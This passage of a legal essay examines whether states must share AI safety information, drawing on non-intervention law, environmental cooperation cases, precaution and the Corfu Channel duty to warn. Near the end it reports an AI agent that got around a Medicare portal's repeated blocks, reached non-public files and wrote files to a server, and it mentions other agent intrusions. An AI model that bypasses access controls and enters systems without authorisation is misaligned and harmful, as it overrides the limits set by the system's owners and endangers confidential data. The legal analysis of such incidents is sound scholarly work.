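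Lawyers disagree more when the request comes from the UN. Some think the UN "intervenes" under Article 2(7) only when it tries to dictate to a state. Others would include a formal recommendation addressed to one state about its domestic affairs. UN organs have mostly acted on the narrower reading. For decades they debated and condemned apartheid, although South Africa objected that it was a domestic matter. A General Assembly resolution inviting all members to report AI incidents would be even less open to that objection, because it would single out no state and let each decide whether to report.

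#### Criticising a refusal

If the United States refuses, the other government can say publicly that the refusal endangers its citizens. Such criticism is not unlawful intervention under the Nicaragua test, because an embarrassed government remains free to keep its policy, though governments often describe it as interference in their internal affairs. The Court accepted that the United States could form its own view of human rights in Nicaragua, but objected to using force to monitor them.

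A 1981 General Assembly declaration gives some support for a stricter rule. It included a duty to abstain from hostile propaganda intended to interfere in another state's affairs. Most Western states opposed the declaration, so it is weak evidence of customary law, and a truthful complaint about one refusal would probably not count as hostile propaganda.

#### Making market access depend on disclosure

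The other government could also ban sales of the model in its territory until the company hands over the results. This would put real pressure on the company, but the rule against intervention protects only states. The government would be regulating its own market, as the Lotus judgment allows, and the United States would remain free to set its own AI policy.

If American law forbids the company to disclose the results, the company cannot satisfy both governments, and the market condition becomes pressure on the United States to change its law. The pressure is even more direct if the other government threatens to impose tariffs on American cars until Washington releases the evaluation.

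Legal sources differ on when economic pressure counts as unlawful intervention. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. The International Court of Justice quoted a 1972 resolution of the Organization of American States that reaffirmed an obligation not to use economic measures to coerce another state and obtain "advantages of any kind". Yet the Court found that an embargo much harsher than a tariff on cars was not intervention. Some lawyers conclude that economic pressure is lawful unless a treaty forbids it. Others read the ruling as limited to its facts and would find coercion if the pressure left the target no realistic choice.

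On either view, an ordinary condition on selling an AI model is probably lawful under the rule of non-intervention. A trade agreement is more likely to restrict such a condition. If the United States had already agreed by treaty to share the evaluation, its complaint would be even weaker, because it would no longer be free to decide whether to disclose it.

#### Taking the data covertly

Finally, the government might send an agent into the company's laboratory to copy the results. This fits the definition of intervention badly, even though it looks like the most serious of the four acts. Coercion normally means forcing a state to choose something, and a government that does not know of the theft is not choosing anything. Some lawyers argue that a state is also coerced when another state deprives it of control over a decision, so the theft would count because it overrides the American decision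 to keep the results secret. That reading would make most successful espionage an unlawful intervention, which is hard to reconcile with how often states spy on one another without calling it intervention.

The United States would have a stronger claim if it alleged a breach of its territorial sovereignty. An agent's secret work for a foreign government on American soil resembles the unauthorised flights over Nicaragua, although lawyers disagree about whether peacetime espionage is unlawful in itself. They also disagree about whether the same rule covers hacking from abroad. Even if the foreign government had a right to receive the evaluation, that would not automatically entitle it to break in and take it.

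### Sovereignty in AI diplomacy

Governments invoke sovereignty for different purposes when they negotiate about AI. The United States invokes it to oppose international control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance "must be local" and warned against international efforts that sacrifice national self-determination.

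He had taken this position at the UN before. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic opinion piece, describes his speech to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* records that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" at that debate, while other states were divided over the Council's role. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a General Assembly committee, called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and insisted that AI governance respect national sovereignty. The same statement described compliance with arms control agreements as essential. The United States was therefore objecting to a particular way of governing AI, not to binding duties on dangerous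 technology in general.

The United States' explicit rejection of global AI governance is fairly new. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts it with American positions under President Biden and in President Trump's first term. The United States declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit earlier in 2025, but its officials did not explicitly reject global governance at that time.

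By June 2026 the US government was describing some room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but said that talks with allies continued about coordinating responses to certain national security threats.

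An American official could warn an ally about a dangerous model without contradicting any of these statements, because a warning gives nobody control over American AI. The statements are good evidence that the United States does not accept a UN regulator. They are weaker evidence that it objects to every duty to share AI safety information, since an objection to an emerging custom has to be clear. But they contain no sign that the United States believes it already has such a duty.

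China defends state sovereignty and supports a larger UN role. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called on countries that supply AI products abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that receive them. It opposed using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains. It also called for more exchange of information on AI governance and supported discussions within the UN on a new international institution. In July 2025, China published an action plan that included respect for sovereignty among its principles, and it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

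The Nicaragua judgment did not treat the embargo as unlawful intervention, so a refusal to export chips would be difficult to call unlawful intervention. China's objection to coercive measures therefore has more diplomatic than legal force. Its call for information exchange is also a political proposal, and China did not accept in the initiative that other states could demand its companies' evaluation results.

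Many states without frontier developers want access to the technology and a say in its rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which China proposed and more than 140 states co-sponsored. Sovereign equality gives every state an equal vote on such resolutions, but they are only recommendations, and states can help build capacity by providing training and computers without sharing any incident data.

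Kratsios offered such states a different account of sovereignty in New Delhi. He told them that "real AI sovereignty" means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of their people, and that the United States would help with financing, infrastructure and technical volunteers. He also noted that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. He promised their governments control over their data and infrastructure, but did not offer access to American incident data or evaluation results. A government could own the data centre and keep every patient record in the country, yet still not know that the model gives dangerous advice on doses.

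## The customary duty to cooperate in preventing cross-border harm

A government in that position could claim a right to be told under customary law. Under the UN Charter, other states must at most consider its request and explain a refusal. Courts have required more of states whose activities threatened a neighbour's river or sea, and more recently of all states in relation to the climate. These rulings show what a duty to share information can involve when one side knows most of the facts about a danger. None of them is about AI, so a claimant would also have to show that the duty extends beyond the environment.

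### Negotiations that can change something

In the 1960s West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the bed of the North Sea. The other two states wanted boundaries equidistant from the nearest coasts, which would have left West Germany a small share because its coast curves inwards. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases (1969), the International Court of Justice held that West Germany did not have to accept this method and that the three states had to negotiate. It added that the negotiations had to be "meaningful", and that they would not be if a state insisted on its own position without considering any change to it.

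Nobody had withheld information in this dispute, so the judgment is no precedent for disclosure, but it does provide a test for bad faith. Suppose a state had a duty to negotiate about incident data. It would fail the test if it gave every request the same refusal and would not even discuss a summary, a confidential briefing or a release after the company had repaired the fault. It would not have to reach an agreement, because the Court accepted that a duty to negotiate does not imply a duty to agree. (Germany and its neighbours did settle their boundaries by treaty in 1971.)

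The three states had to negotiate because they all claimed the same seabed. A state that wants a foreign company's test results has no comparable claim to them.

### Exchanging information before anyone has proved harm

On 3 October 2001 the United Kingdom authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea coast, to make nuclear fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides, known as MOX. Ireland feared radioactive discharges, accidents and terrorist attacks, so it began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It also asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for temporary orders to apply until the arbitrators could sit.

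ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001) records that Ireland accused the United Kingdom of refusing to share information and of failing to properly assess the MOX plant's effects on the Irish Sea. Ireland also objected that the British government had authorised the plant while a separate dispute about access to information, under a convention on the north-east Atlantic, was still pending.

ITLOS refused to suspend the authorisation because it saw no urgent need to in the short time before the arbitrators took over. But it considered cooperation a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, under general international law as well as the Convention, and wrote that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about the plant's risks. It unanimously ordered them to begin consultations at once, exchange "further information" about possible consequences for the Irish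 Sea, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution as appropriate. Greenpeace's *United Nations tribunal judgement should stop UK plutonium MOX plant* (2001) reproduces the operative words of the order, which was milder than that title suggests.

Ireland obtained the MOX order without first proving that the plant would pollute the sea, which it could hardly have done without British information. A state that wants the evaluation results for an unreleased foreign model has the same difficulty, so the order is probably its most useful precedent. However, the order was temporary, did not find that the United Kingdom had broken the law, and did not name any document that the United Kingdom had to hand over. Both states had also joined a convention that contains duties to cooperate and gave Ireland access to a tribunal. A state worried about a foreign AI model would have to find such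 duties and a tribunal elsewhere.

### Informing a neighbour before the decision

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty required a state planning works that could affect the river to inform a joint commission (CARU) and notify the other state of its plans. Two companies later planned pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank. According to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010), Uruguay authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world in 2005 over strenuous Argentine objections, and the mill has operated since November 2007.

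Uruguay had issued the initial environmental authorisations for both mills without informing CARU, and it had not notified Argentina of the plans as the treaty required. The International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), reports that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. A state can therefore break the law by failing to notify another state of a plan, even if a court finds no unlawful harm. Argentina gained little in practice, because the Court treated its declaration of the breach as sufficient redress and the operating mill stayed open.

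The judgment is unusually precise about who must inform whom, and when. International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in pulp mills dispute* explains that Uruguay had to inform the commission as soon as its plan was detailed enough for a preliminary assessment. Information the commission received from the companies did not fulfil this duty, because the treaty placed it on the state. Uruguay also relied on a 2004 understanding between the two foreign ministers, but the Court rejected this defence because Uruguay had never sent the required information.

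In the Pulp Mills case (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached a treaty duty to notify Argentina of two planned mills, and that information from the mill companies could not replace that notice. If the United States had made a similar treaty promise to Singapore, an email from an American developer to a Singaporean hospital would not fulfil it. But Uruguay knew about the mills because the companies needed its permission to build them, whereas a government that does not license AI models may not learn of a new model until the day it is released.

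It is less clear how much of this duty would exist without the treaty. International Law Observer describes the duty to inform the commission as inherent in the customary duty to prevent harm. That seems right about the principle, but the treaty created the commission and set the steps Uruguay had to follow. The Court did recognise that general international law may now require a state to assess the environmental impact of a planned industrial activity that could seriously harm a shared resource across a border. Testing an AI model before release serves a similar purpose. However, the Court left each state to decide what the assessment should contain, and a duty to assess a risk does not by itself oblige a state to send the assessment abroad.

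### From two neighbours to every state

In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of a group of small island states. Advisory opinions answer legal questions rather than decide disputes. The tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions can count as marine pollution under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and that parties to the Convention must cooperate continuously, meaningfully and in good faith to prevent this pollution. One article of the Convention requires them to cooperate in promoting studies, carrying out research and "encouraging the exchange of information and data" about marine pollution, but it does not require them to hand over particular data.

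The International Court of Justice followed on 23 July 2025 with an opinion that covers customary law as well as treaties, and therefore concerns every state. Paragraph 457(3)(B), as reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), sets out two customary duties on which the judges were unanimous. States must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system and other parts of the environment, and they must cooperate in good faith to prevent such harm. The second duty "requires sustained and continuous forms of co-operation". The opinion is a weighty statement of existing law, though it does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case.

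The Court explained that good faith governs cooperation under custom as well as under treaties. States do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to agree on some form of collective action. They have some freedom to choose how they cooperate, but they may not use it as an excuse for doing too little, or present their cooperation as an "entirely voluntary contribution" that nobody may scrutinise. A state outside the climate treaties may satisfy custom by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way. If it does not, it must show that its own policies comply with custom.

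This duty goes well beyond the Charter-supported duty to answer requests. A state under this broader duty could not send one report, call it voluntary and then stop reporting.

The Court did not order disclosure, but its reasoning covers both gathering and sharing information. States must, as far as their resources allow, actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. They "need to pursue" technical cooperation and knowledge-sharing, because their ability to prevent harm depends on shared information. They must also sometimes notify and consult other states about risks, which the Court considered particularly appropriate for information needed for meaningful cooperation.

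If the duty to seek information applied to AI, a government could not protect itself by not asking a company for a worrying evaluation. The Court also expects more of states with greater resources and expertise, which for AI would chiefly mean the United States and China. But the need to pursue knowledge-sharing initiatives does not oblige a state to release a particular report. A state could meet it through joint research or expert meetings while keeping some test results secret.

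### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

The Court called the risk to the climate "indisputably established". Experts disagree much more about how dangerous AI is, especially about whether it could cause human extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must regulate AI despite this disagreement.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, provides that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They point out that states have also written precaution into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They argue that AI meets the threshold for applying it because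 extinction would be irreversible and many experts take the danger seriously.

Lawyers disagree about whether precaution obliges a state to act or only justifies a state's choice to act. Druzin and colleagues favour an obligation. They rely partly on a 2011 opinion by the ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber, which held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks.

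Druzin and colleagues also rely on the right to life. Under human rights law, a state must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect them from threats from others, including private companies. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, described this as a duty to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in a later case it considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities, and has applied the duty to protect life to a waste-collection site and a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues infer that a state must assess the risks of AI and create a legal framework to control them. A practical advantage of relying on the right to life is that human rights courts and committees can already hear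 complaints, while there might be no court to hear a claim based on precaution alone.

The article has much less on cooperation between states. It proposes that a requirement of caution "can be interpreted as an obligation of states to cooperate" against potentially irreversible threats, and cites the MOX order as an example. This adds a reason for sharing information, because states can reduce uncertainty about the size of a danger by pooling what they know. The duty to regulate would also help indirectly, since a government that supervises its AI companies will collect information it could share. But Druzin and colleagues do not argue that one state must give another its evaluation results.

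Their argument also fits AI safety information better when the danger is uncertain and possibly irreversible, as when an evaluation suggests that a model might escape human control. A state that wants a warning about a known danger, such as a fault that makes a model give wrong advice on doses, does not need the precautionary principle. The ordinary duty to prevent harm would suit its claim better, if that duty covers AI at all.

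Druzin and colleagues also discuss a stronger version of precaution, under which the developer would have to show that a product is safe before selling it. In a 1995 case on French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry gave a reason for shifting the burden of proof: the party that creates a danger may hold most of the information about it. This describes frontier AI companies well, and having to prove safety would require them to disclose their tests, at least to the regulator. However, Druzin and colleagues concede that the idea lacks enough international support. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the river treaty but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

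### Doubts about precaution

Druzin and colleagues cite two authorities that cast doubt on their first step. One, the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, wrote in 2007 that in general international law "the reach of the precautionary principle is restricted to the environment". He believes that environmental law requires states to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible harm, but he doubts that this duty extends beyond environmental law.

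In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on European restrictions on genetically modified products. It observed that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a principle of general or customary law, and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one.

Courts have given precaution more legal weight since 2006, which weakens the panel's doubts. The ITLOS chamber saw a trend towards making precaution part of custom in 2011, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice held that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in meeting their customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. But the Court used precaution to decide how careful a state must be when it already has a duty to prevent harm. It did not hold that precaution creates such a duty, and it was discussing only the environment, so Trouwborst's objection still applies.

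The examples from other fields do not fully answer him either. Under the WTO agreement on food safety, a member "may" take provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. This allows a government to restrict imports, but does not oblige it to regulate its own industry or inform anyone else. The EU's courts do treat precaution as a duty to protect health, but they apply EU law, which does not bind the United States or China.

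Trouwborst's objection has less force against the argument from the right to life, because states must protect life whether or not the threat is environmental. But the Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach only in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, and its general comments are influential but not binding. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so a claim against China would have to rest on the right to life in customary law. The remedies may also be unsuitable, because people whose government failed to protect their lives can ask for regulation, an investigation or compensation, but another government that wants a test report has no obvious role in such a case.

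### What carries over to AI

Even without the precautionary principle, a claimant could argue that the duty to cooperate extends from the environment to AI. Several of the Court's reasons for the duty would support this: uncoordinated efforts by individual states may achieve little, states depend on one another, and good faith governs their cooperation. These reasons also apply to a powerful AI model that people anywhere can download.

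In the climate opinion, the Court also applied the long-standing duty to prevent environmental harm to greenhouse gas emissions from every country, without requiring proof of a separate custom on those gases. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm across a border, such as fumes drifting from a smelter. A claimant might therefore argue that no separate custom is needed for AI either.

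The Court's reasoning is hard to apply to AI because AI, unlike the climate, is not part of the environment. When the Court held that the duty to cooperate was customary, it relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration "in so far as" the duty appears in many specifically environmental instruments, including the Stockholm and Rio declarations and the climate treaties, and on related state practice. States have built up nothing comparable for AI over a similar period. The Court also reasoned from the shared character of rivers and the climate system, whereas a frontier model belongs to a company. It recalled that a court may not anticipate the law before the lawmaker has made it. On balance, the opinion is a good model for a duty to share AI safety information but poor evidence that the duty already exists.

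Some AI safety information may still fall within the existing environmental duty. For example, a chemical plant on a border river might use an AI agent to control its valves, and tests might show that the agent sometimes opens them at the wrong moment. The danger to the river would be environmental even though the fault was in software, so the plant's home state would have to exercise due diligence, which could include warning and consulting its neighbour about the test results. The duty probably would not require the state to share information about a fault that endangered only bank accounts.

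### Evidence of a custom for AI itself

In the North Sea case, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equal-distance boundaries had become customary law, and they pointed to several states that had drawn them. The Court rejected this argument, partly because nothing showed that those states had felt legally bound to do so. It also said the practice should include that of the states "whose interests are specially affected".

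For AI, the specially affected states must include the United States and China. A claimant could add states that use AI heavily, such as Singapore, because they bear the risk of faults they did not cause. But a rule that only the user states accepted would be hard to invoke against the states that develop AI.

The clearest evidence of a customary duty would be a government releasing incident data and stating that international law requires it to. A formal protest that another state broke the law by withholding a warning would also help, particularly if the accused state replied that it had shared enough rather than that it had no duty to share. Governments could also publish legal positions on the question, as many have done on cyber operations. National laws that require regulators to pass incident reports to foreign governments would be good evidence of practice, though a legislature might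 pass such a law for convenience and not because it believed international law required it.

By late 2026 governments were cooperating a fair amount on AI safety, but there was little sign that they regarded this as a legal duty. The United States, China and 26 other countries had agreed to cooperate on AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but only in a political declaration. American and British government institutes had tested models together under a memorandum of understanding, which governments usually choose when they want to avoid legal obligations. National and EU rules on company reporting create practice within a jurisdiction, not between states.

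The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, adopted in May 2024, is better evidence because it is a treaty and has an article on international cooperation. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but note that its drafters deliberately kept its principles very general. A treaty can help form a custom if enough states join, including those it affects most. It can also suggest that no custom exists yet, since governments sometimes make a promise in a treaty because they believe no existing rule obliges them.

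The two main AI powers have not described sharing AI safety information as a customary duty in their principal statements on AI governance, so a claimant would struggle to prove that an AI-specific duty exists.

A duty to cooperate in preventing cross-border harm from AI would be better based on an older rule that is not limited to environmental harm, such as the one the International Court of Justice applied in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which concerned sea mines. If that rule covers AI, the United States is too late to exempt itself by objecting.

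## Warning other states about AI incidents

The International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case is still the main authority for a duty to warn other states of a known danger. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, the Saumarez and the Volage, struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and forty-five sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because it had not warned the ships.

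### What Albania knew

The United Kingdom argued that Albania had laid the mines itself or had let Yugoslavia lay them. It could not prove either claim, and the Court never established who laid the mines. The Court still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania knew about the minefield and gave no warning. Albania should have announced the danger to shipping in general and warned the approaching destroyers. Even if the mines had been in the water for only a few hours, Albania had time to warn the destroyers, since nearly two hours passed between the first sighting and the first explosion.

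The Court based the duty on considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Freedom of maritime communication is irrelevant to AI. Considerations of humanity would apply to a model that gives hospitals dangerous dosing advice, but hardly to one that copies a spreadsheet. A general duty to warn about AI incidents would therefore have to rest mostly on the territorial obligation.

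Albania denied knowing about the mines. The Court refused to infer knowledge merely from Albania's control of its waters. But that control prevented the United Kingdom from gathering evidence there, so the Court let it rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had objected to foreign ships passing without its permission. Experts who visited the coast reported that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

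The judgment is most useful for AI because it held Albania responsible for failing to warn about the mines, without requiring that Albania be responsible for the mines themselves. Similarly, a government might have to warn others about a private company's dangerous act even if that act is not attributable to the state, meaning that the law does not treat it as the state's own conduct.

The requirement of knowledge is much harder to meet. Albanian lookouts could see the channel, but no government watches every computer in its territory, and a government does not automatically know what a company knows. Because the Court found that Albania actually knew, it did not have to decide whether a state is also responsible if it merely should have known. In 2007 it accepted the lower standard for genocide, holding that a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk.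 That ruling interpreted the Genocide Convention, so it is only an analogy for AI.

### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

In 2001, the International Law Commission set out a more detailed scheme in 19 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, and the UN General Assembly has only commended them to governments. They bind states only where they reflect customary international law or another binding rule.

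Article 1 limits the scheme to lawful activities that involve a risk of "significant" transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". According to the Commission's commentary, significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property or the environment in another state. Under Article 2, risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which would cover the more catastrophic outcomes people fear from AI.

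The articles require a state to share information at several stages.

| Article | When it applies | What the state where the activity takes place must do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | An assessment indicates a risk of significant transboundary harm | Notify the state likely to be affected in good time, and send the assessment and the information behind it |
| 12 | The activity is under way | Exchange available information relevant to preventing or reducing the harm, as the other state must also do |
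| 17 | An emergency occurs | Notify the state likely to be affected without delay, by the fastest means available, and send all relevant information it has |

Article 17 comes closest to a duty to report AI incidents. It requires states to report quickly but, unlike some treaties on specific dangers, sets no deadline in hours. Article 14 lets a state withhold some information for reasons such as national security.

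The words "physical consequences" exclude many of the harms AI can cause. The Commission wanted to leave out harm from, for example, one state's monetary policy. A river poisoned by an AI-controlled chemical plant would clearly qualify. A patient who receives the wrong dose also suffers physical harm, but the harm is connected to the developer's country only through software and a doctor's decision, and a government could argue that this is not the kind of link the Commission meant.

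Many other harms fall outside the articles on any reading. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) defines cross-border AI harms as those whose effects, scale or causes extend beyond one state's territory. One of its examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. That harm crossed a border, but it was to his reputation. Unauthorised access to confidential files is closer to the mayor's case than to the poisoned river, at least if nothing stops working as a result.

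### When notification is due

In 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the San Juan River, near its border with Costa Rica, and Costa Rica later started building a road along the river. Each complained that the other had not given notice or properly assessed the environmental risk. The International Court of Justice decided both complaints in 2015 and set out the order in which the duties arise. A state planning an activity must first find out whether it carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must assess the environmental impact. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

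The International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua did not have to notify Costa Rica about its dredging because the dredging posed no risk of significant transboundary harm. Costa Rica's road did pose such a risk, given its size and closeness to the river. Costa Rica had therefore broken the law by starting work without an assessment, and the Court saw no need to decide whether it should also have notified Nicaragua. A state that skips the assessment may avoid a ruling on whether it should have notified its neighbor, although it still breaks the law.

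The Court confirmed the threshold in 2022 in the Silala case, between Chile and Bolivia. Chile complained that Bolivia had not told it about projects, including a fish farm and a military post, near the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. Chile argued that Bolivia had to give notice of any measure that might affect the river. The Court held that custom requires notice only of planned activities that pose a risk of significant harm, and it rejected the claim because Chile had not shown such a risk.

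If these rules covered AI, a state would not have to report every odd test result, and a government that wanted a foreign evaluation would need some reason to think the danger was significant. The rulings also concern planned activities, and a government could in principle examine a company's plan to let an experimental agent use the internet. Once the agent has broken into something, the analogy is with the warning in Corfu Channel or the emergency notice in Article 17, and an earlier assessment would mainly show what the government already knew.

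### Two disagreements about cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether the Corfu Channel obligation applies to computer networks as a general duty of due diligence, the care a state must take to stop activities under its jurisdiction from harming other states. They also disagree about whether a state breaches another's sovereignty merely by getting into its computers. The table lists the published positions of several governments and the African Union.

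| Position | Binding duty of due diligence online? | Does a state breach sovereignty by unauthorised access alone? |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes | Yes, if it attacks French systems |
| Germany (2021) | Yes | Not if the effects are negligible |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not convinced that one exists yet | Not in every case |
| United Kingdom (2018 and 2021) | Not enough state practice | No, sovereignty is not a separate rule here |
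| United States (2016 and 2021) | Not enough practice or acceptance as law | No |

The Netherlands, Finland and Japan also accept a duty of due diligence online, while Israel doubts that it is more than a voluntary norm. Supporters of the duty argue that Corfu Channel set a rule for a state's whole territory, so nobody has to prove a new customary rule for cables and servers. Sceptics answer that states have discussed the same idea at the UN as something they "should" do, which suggests they do not regard it as law. This inference is reasonable but weak, because the UN report on cyber security that all member states accepted in March 2021 says expressly that voluntary norms do not replace or alter binding obligations.

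The United States, which has the most frontier AI companies, is among the states sceptical that the Corfu Channel rule extends to computer networks. Its position comes too late to affect the rule itself, but makes it harder to argue that states generally accept the extension.

Just Security supports a broad version of the duty for AI agents, which would "arguably" cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as governments. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of cyber law by a group of experts, has a narrower due diligence rule, which covers operations that affect another state's rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for it. The experts did not think the duty required states to monitor their networks for such operations.

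The dispute over sovereignty affects the duty to warn because *Corfu Channel* concerned acts contrary to other states' rights. If a state may lawfully enter a foreign government's computers just to look around, it is difficult to argue that a company's agent violates that government's rights by doing the same. The argument is much easier to make on the African view. Even then, one objection is that only states owe one another respect for sovereignty, so a private company cannot breach it. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, the test is whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state of origin had conducted it. That seems the better approach, since the Court in *Corfu Channel* did not need to know whether a state had laid the mines.

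### Voluntary norms and a list of contacts

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour online, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Under these norms, states should consider how best to exchange information about criminal and terrorist use of networks, and should respond to appropriate requests for help when someone attacks another state's critical infrastructure. They should also encourage people to report security weaknesses responsibly, and should themselves share information about available remedies. According to Just Security, these norms already cover AI agents that act online.

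Another norm is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" committed through information technology. It echoes Corfu Channel, but its wording fits AI companies badly because, in general, only a state or an international organisation can commit an internationally wrongful act. If a company's AI agent broke into a foreign ministry without any government's involvement, the norm might not apply.

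The 2021 experts' guidance also assumes that the victim learns about the attack first. The affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, which should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps to help. With frontier AI, the company may find out months before the victim does, and the guidance is less useful to a state that does not yet know it has been attacked.

In May 2024 the UN opened a global directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical expert for other governments to contact. The directory is for governments rather than companies, and participation is voluntary. A government can use it to warn another about an incident, but the directory does not oblige it to do so.

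### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The case is a good test of the duty to warn because the Australian government has made public much of what happened.

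Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the main facts in New York on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). On 18 June, OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. When the portal repeatedly blocked its requests for information, the model found a way around the blocks, reached both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament, dates the access to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

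#### Origin

OpenAI is an American company and has acknowledged that the agent was its, so the United States is the obvious state of origin. The published accounts do not give the location of the researchers or the computers running the agent. If the computers were in a third country, Australia would have to choose between the state with authority over the company and the state where the computers were. The Commission's 2001 articles cover activities under a state's jurisdiction or control as well as those on its territory, which would favour a claim against the United States. The wording of Corfu Channel is less helpful to that claim because it refers to territory.

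Other cases may be harder to trace. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents' activity on American government websites in September. According to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), it found some rogue activity that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. If nobody knows whose agent was involved, a government cannot know which state to ask for a warning.

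#### What the US government knew

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after it began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It is unknown whether OpenAI told anyone in the US government before it told Australia, or whether and when American officials learned of the incident some other way. Whether and when the US government knew is the most important missing fact, because under Corfu Channel a state's duty to warn depends on its knowledge.

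If American officials learned of the access in August and said nothing, Australia would have a serious argument, provided it could overcome the disagreements about cyberspace. If they learned of it on 10 September, when OpenAI notified Australia, they had little to add. If they first heard of it from Albanese's press conference, Australia could complain only that they should have known.

Some evidence supports that last complaint. OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models (Sparke Helmore, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*). That report gave the US government good reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents had entered other systems, including foreign ones. Former officials also warned in August of unintended intrusions into government systems by AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census,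 SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). But a general warning does not prove that the United States knew of a particular intrusion in Canberra, and the Corfu Channel standard of proof is strict. The report and the warning both came after 18 June, so neither shows whether the United States could have foreseen the Medicare incident.

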